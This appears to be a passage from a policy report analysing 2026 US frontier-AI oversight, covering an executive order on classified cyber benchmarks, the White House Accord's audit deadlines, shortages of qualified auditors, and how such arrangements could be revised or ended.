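On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies were then to design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The signed order cut the requested period of access before release to a month, from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

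The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). An article in Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created such a system anyway, because it invoked no statute that would allow one.

Export controls do have a statute behind them, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, the new Claude Fable 5. On 10 June, Anthropic had itself proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse releases. The models returned on 1 July.

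By then OpenAI had also accepted limits, confirming on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did so under pressure from the administration and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

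### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several writers think the US now licenses frontier models in effect, if not formally. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but concluded from the limits on GPT-5.6 that it was not. In October, Lawfare also described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing in the title of an analysis.

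They are right about the effect on the two companies, but officials hadn't finished writing the voluntary framework, so it can't have caused that effect. The government already had a compulsory power, and once it had used that power against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Any government with such a power will find it hard to run a testing programme that developers experience as voluntary, even if its documents say that it is.

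People would have learned more from an ordinary licensing system, in which applicants can normally read the standard, receive reasons for a refusal and appeal. Here the benchmark is secret and the framework unpublished, so a developer preparing its next model can't easily tell what evidence would satisfy the government. Outside reviewers can't compare their judgement with the government's either. Still, Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and no published rule obliges officials to treat the next model the same way.

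The benchmark may outlast the restrictions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees it as a basis for a mandatory system, because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That would be useful if the benchmark is good, but a classified test could become the official definition of a dangerous model before outside researchers have had a chance to criticise it.

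### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls on their models, give staff the authority to monitor them, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

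Even supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI disagreed about where it would lead. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, although Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

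The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the details. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

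The companies have four weeks to find an auditor, who may start a month before any standards are agreed. The committee could also meet before the standards have been used. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies with so little time will probably hire people they already know and write down what they already do. Some of that may be good practice, but the hurry makes it more likely that current practices become the industry's minimum.

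### Who could do the audits

Khan found in June that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI did "not meaningfully exist". OpenAI's proposal implicitly depended on CAISI to help build that pool and certify its members. Khan also questioned why the auditors should be private. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, relies on private assessors because officials could not check so many services themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be quicker to set up. They might also be more independent, since the companies wouldn't be paying them. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, though the agency would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

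The severity of the shortage depends on what the companies mean by an audit. One assessment a year at each of the six companies, on the scale of METR's autumn work at Anthropic, would keep three people busy full time. If each company wanted six evaluators working inside it, as Anthropic has from METR, the companies would need 36 in total, which is more than METR's technical staff. Few other organisations have people with comparable experience.

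As Desai complains, the accord doesn't define who may do this work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and might benefit from rules that favour established firms. But their worry is reasonable, because a company with four weeks to hire an auditor has little reason to look for the strictest one.

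Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Earlier voluntary work trained some of the technical evaluators. METR's staff practised by testing unreleased models and reviewing Anthropic's reports, and SecureBio's staff practised by building tests and running assessments. Most assurance professionals learned their trade in finance, privacy and cybersecurity, so the voluntary AI programmes did little to train them.

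Suppose an assurance professional audits the developer in the worked example. The auditor confirms that the records of the 80-person trial match the safety report, that the right executive signed it and that staff followed the company's procedure. Every check passes, because the procedure has no rule about how many people a trial needs. A technical evaluator would be more likely to object that groups of 40 are too small, but might not think to ask whether the executive signed before or after choosing the launch date. A mixed team could catch both problems, as long as the contract let it question the procedure as well as check compliance.

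### Putting skill to use or fixing immature methods

If the accord became law, people who learned to review safety arguments as volunteers would have more power to apply that skill. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the questions in its staff survey. An auditor with a legal right to company records could demand them at the start. The FAA's experience with Part 5 also suggests a requirement can preserve much of what volunteers have learned, even if they have to redo some work.

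On the other hand, a law might require methods that nobody has properly tested. The usual protection is public rulemaking, in which an American agency generally has to publish a draft of any binding rule, invite comments and give reasons. Khan sees open consultation as a defence against industry capture, and it would also let a statistician object before 40 people per group became the official minimum. The June framework and the companies' internal standards have had no comparable process. If an agency later copied them into a rule, the public could comment, but the companies would already have built their systems around them and would have good reason to resist changes.

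Public rulemaking can be slow, though. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A benchmark that took four years to approve would probably be too easy for new models by the time it became official.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this conflict by putting duties in law and leaving methods to guidance that an agency revises in public. A duty to report how many people took part in a trial, or to show an auditor the original records, should still make sense when models are far more capable, but a particular benchmark or group size may not. Enacting the duties early would put reviewers' skills to use.

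### Revising or ending each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who can change or end it | What could keep a bad version in place |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case sketches and risk reports | Their authors | Other developers copy the format |
| Testing agreements | The government and the developer | Officials adopt one test as the measure of danger |
| Transparency-report laws | The legislature, or an agency that can make rules | Other states copy the wording |
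| Funded evaluation research | The funder, when a grant ends | Researchers keep an old test so that they can compare models |
| Structured access | The developer and the evaluator | Later contracts copy the first one |
| White House Accord | The companies and the administration | Customers start to demand the same audits |

The transparency laws are the hardest of these to correct, especially in California, where legislators would probably have to amend SB 53 to require group sizes in every summary. A federal law that overrode state laws would leave less room to try different rules. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before federal tests were ready, the country could for a time have neither state rules nor federal tests.

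But a company can also easily abandon an arrangement that is easy to correct, as Anthropic showed when it replaced its safety policy. An auditor who finds a serious problem under the accord cannot be sure that the company will still be taking part a year later.

Review dates and expiry clauses could help with both problems if lawmakers attach them to the right things. A review date makes somebody reconsider a requirement, while an expiry clause ends it unless somebody renews it. An expiry clause on the audits themselves would be risky. Congress is at an impasse over AI, so the audits might lapse because legislators couldn't agree, and firms would hesitate to train auditors for work that might disappear. Expiry clauses are better suited to audit methods. Suppose official guidance recommended 40 people per group but lapsed after a year unless the agency published its reasons for keeping it.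 The agency would have to work out what a trial of that size can detect, and would probably discover the mistake.

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but would let them release the models without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. An understaffed agency would lose its influence when many new models arrived at once. A safer version would still let the release go ahead, but would require CAISI to finish the evaluation afterwards and the developer to publish its response.

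The deadlines announced in December include no date for revising the companies' minimum standards. The companies could schedule a revision for six months after the first audits and ask each auditor to list the problems the standards missed. Auditors could then improve the standards before many customers or contracts depend on them.
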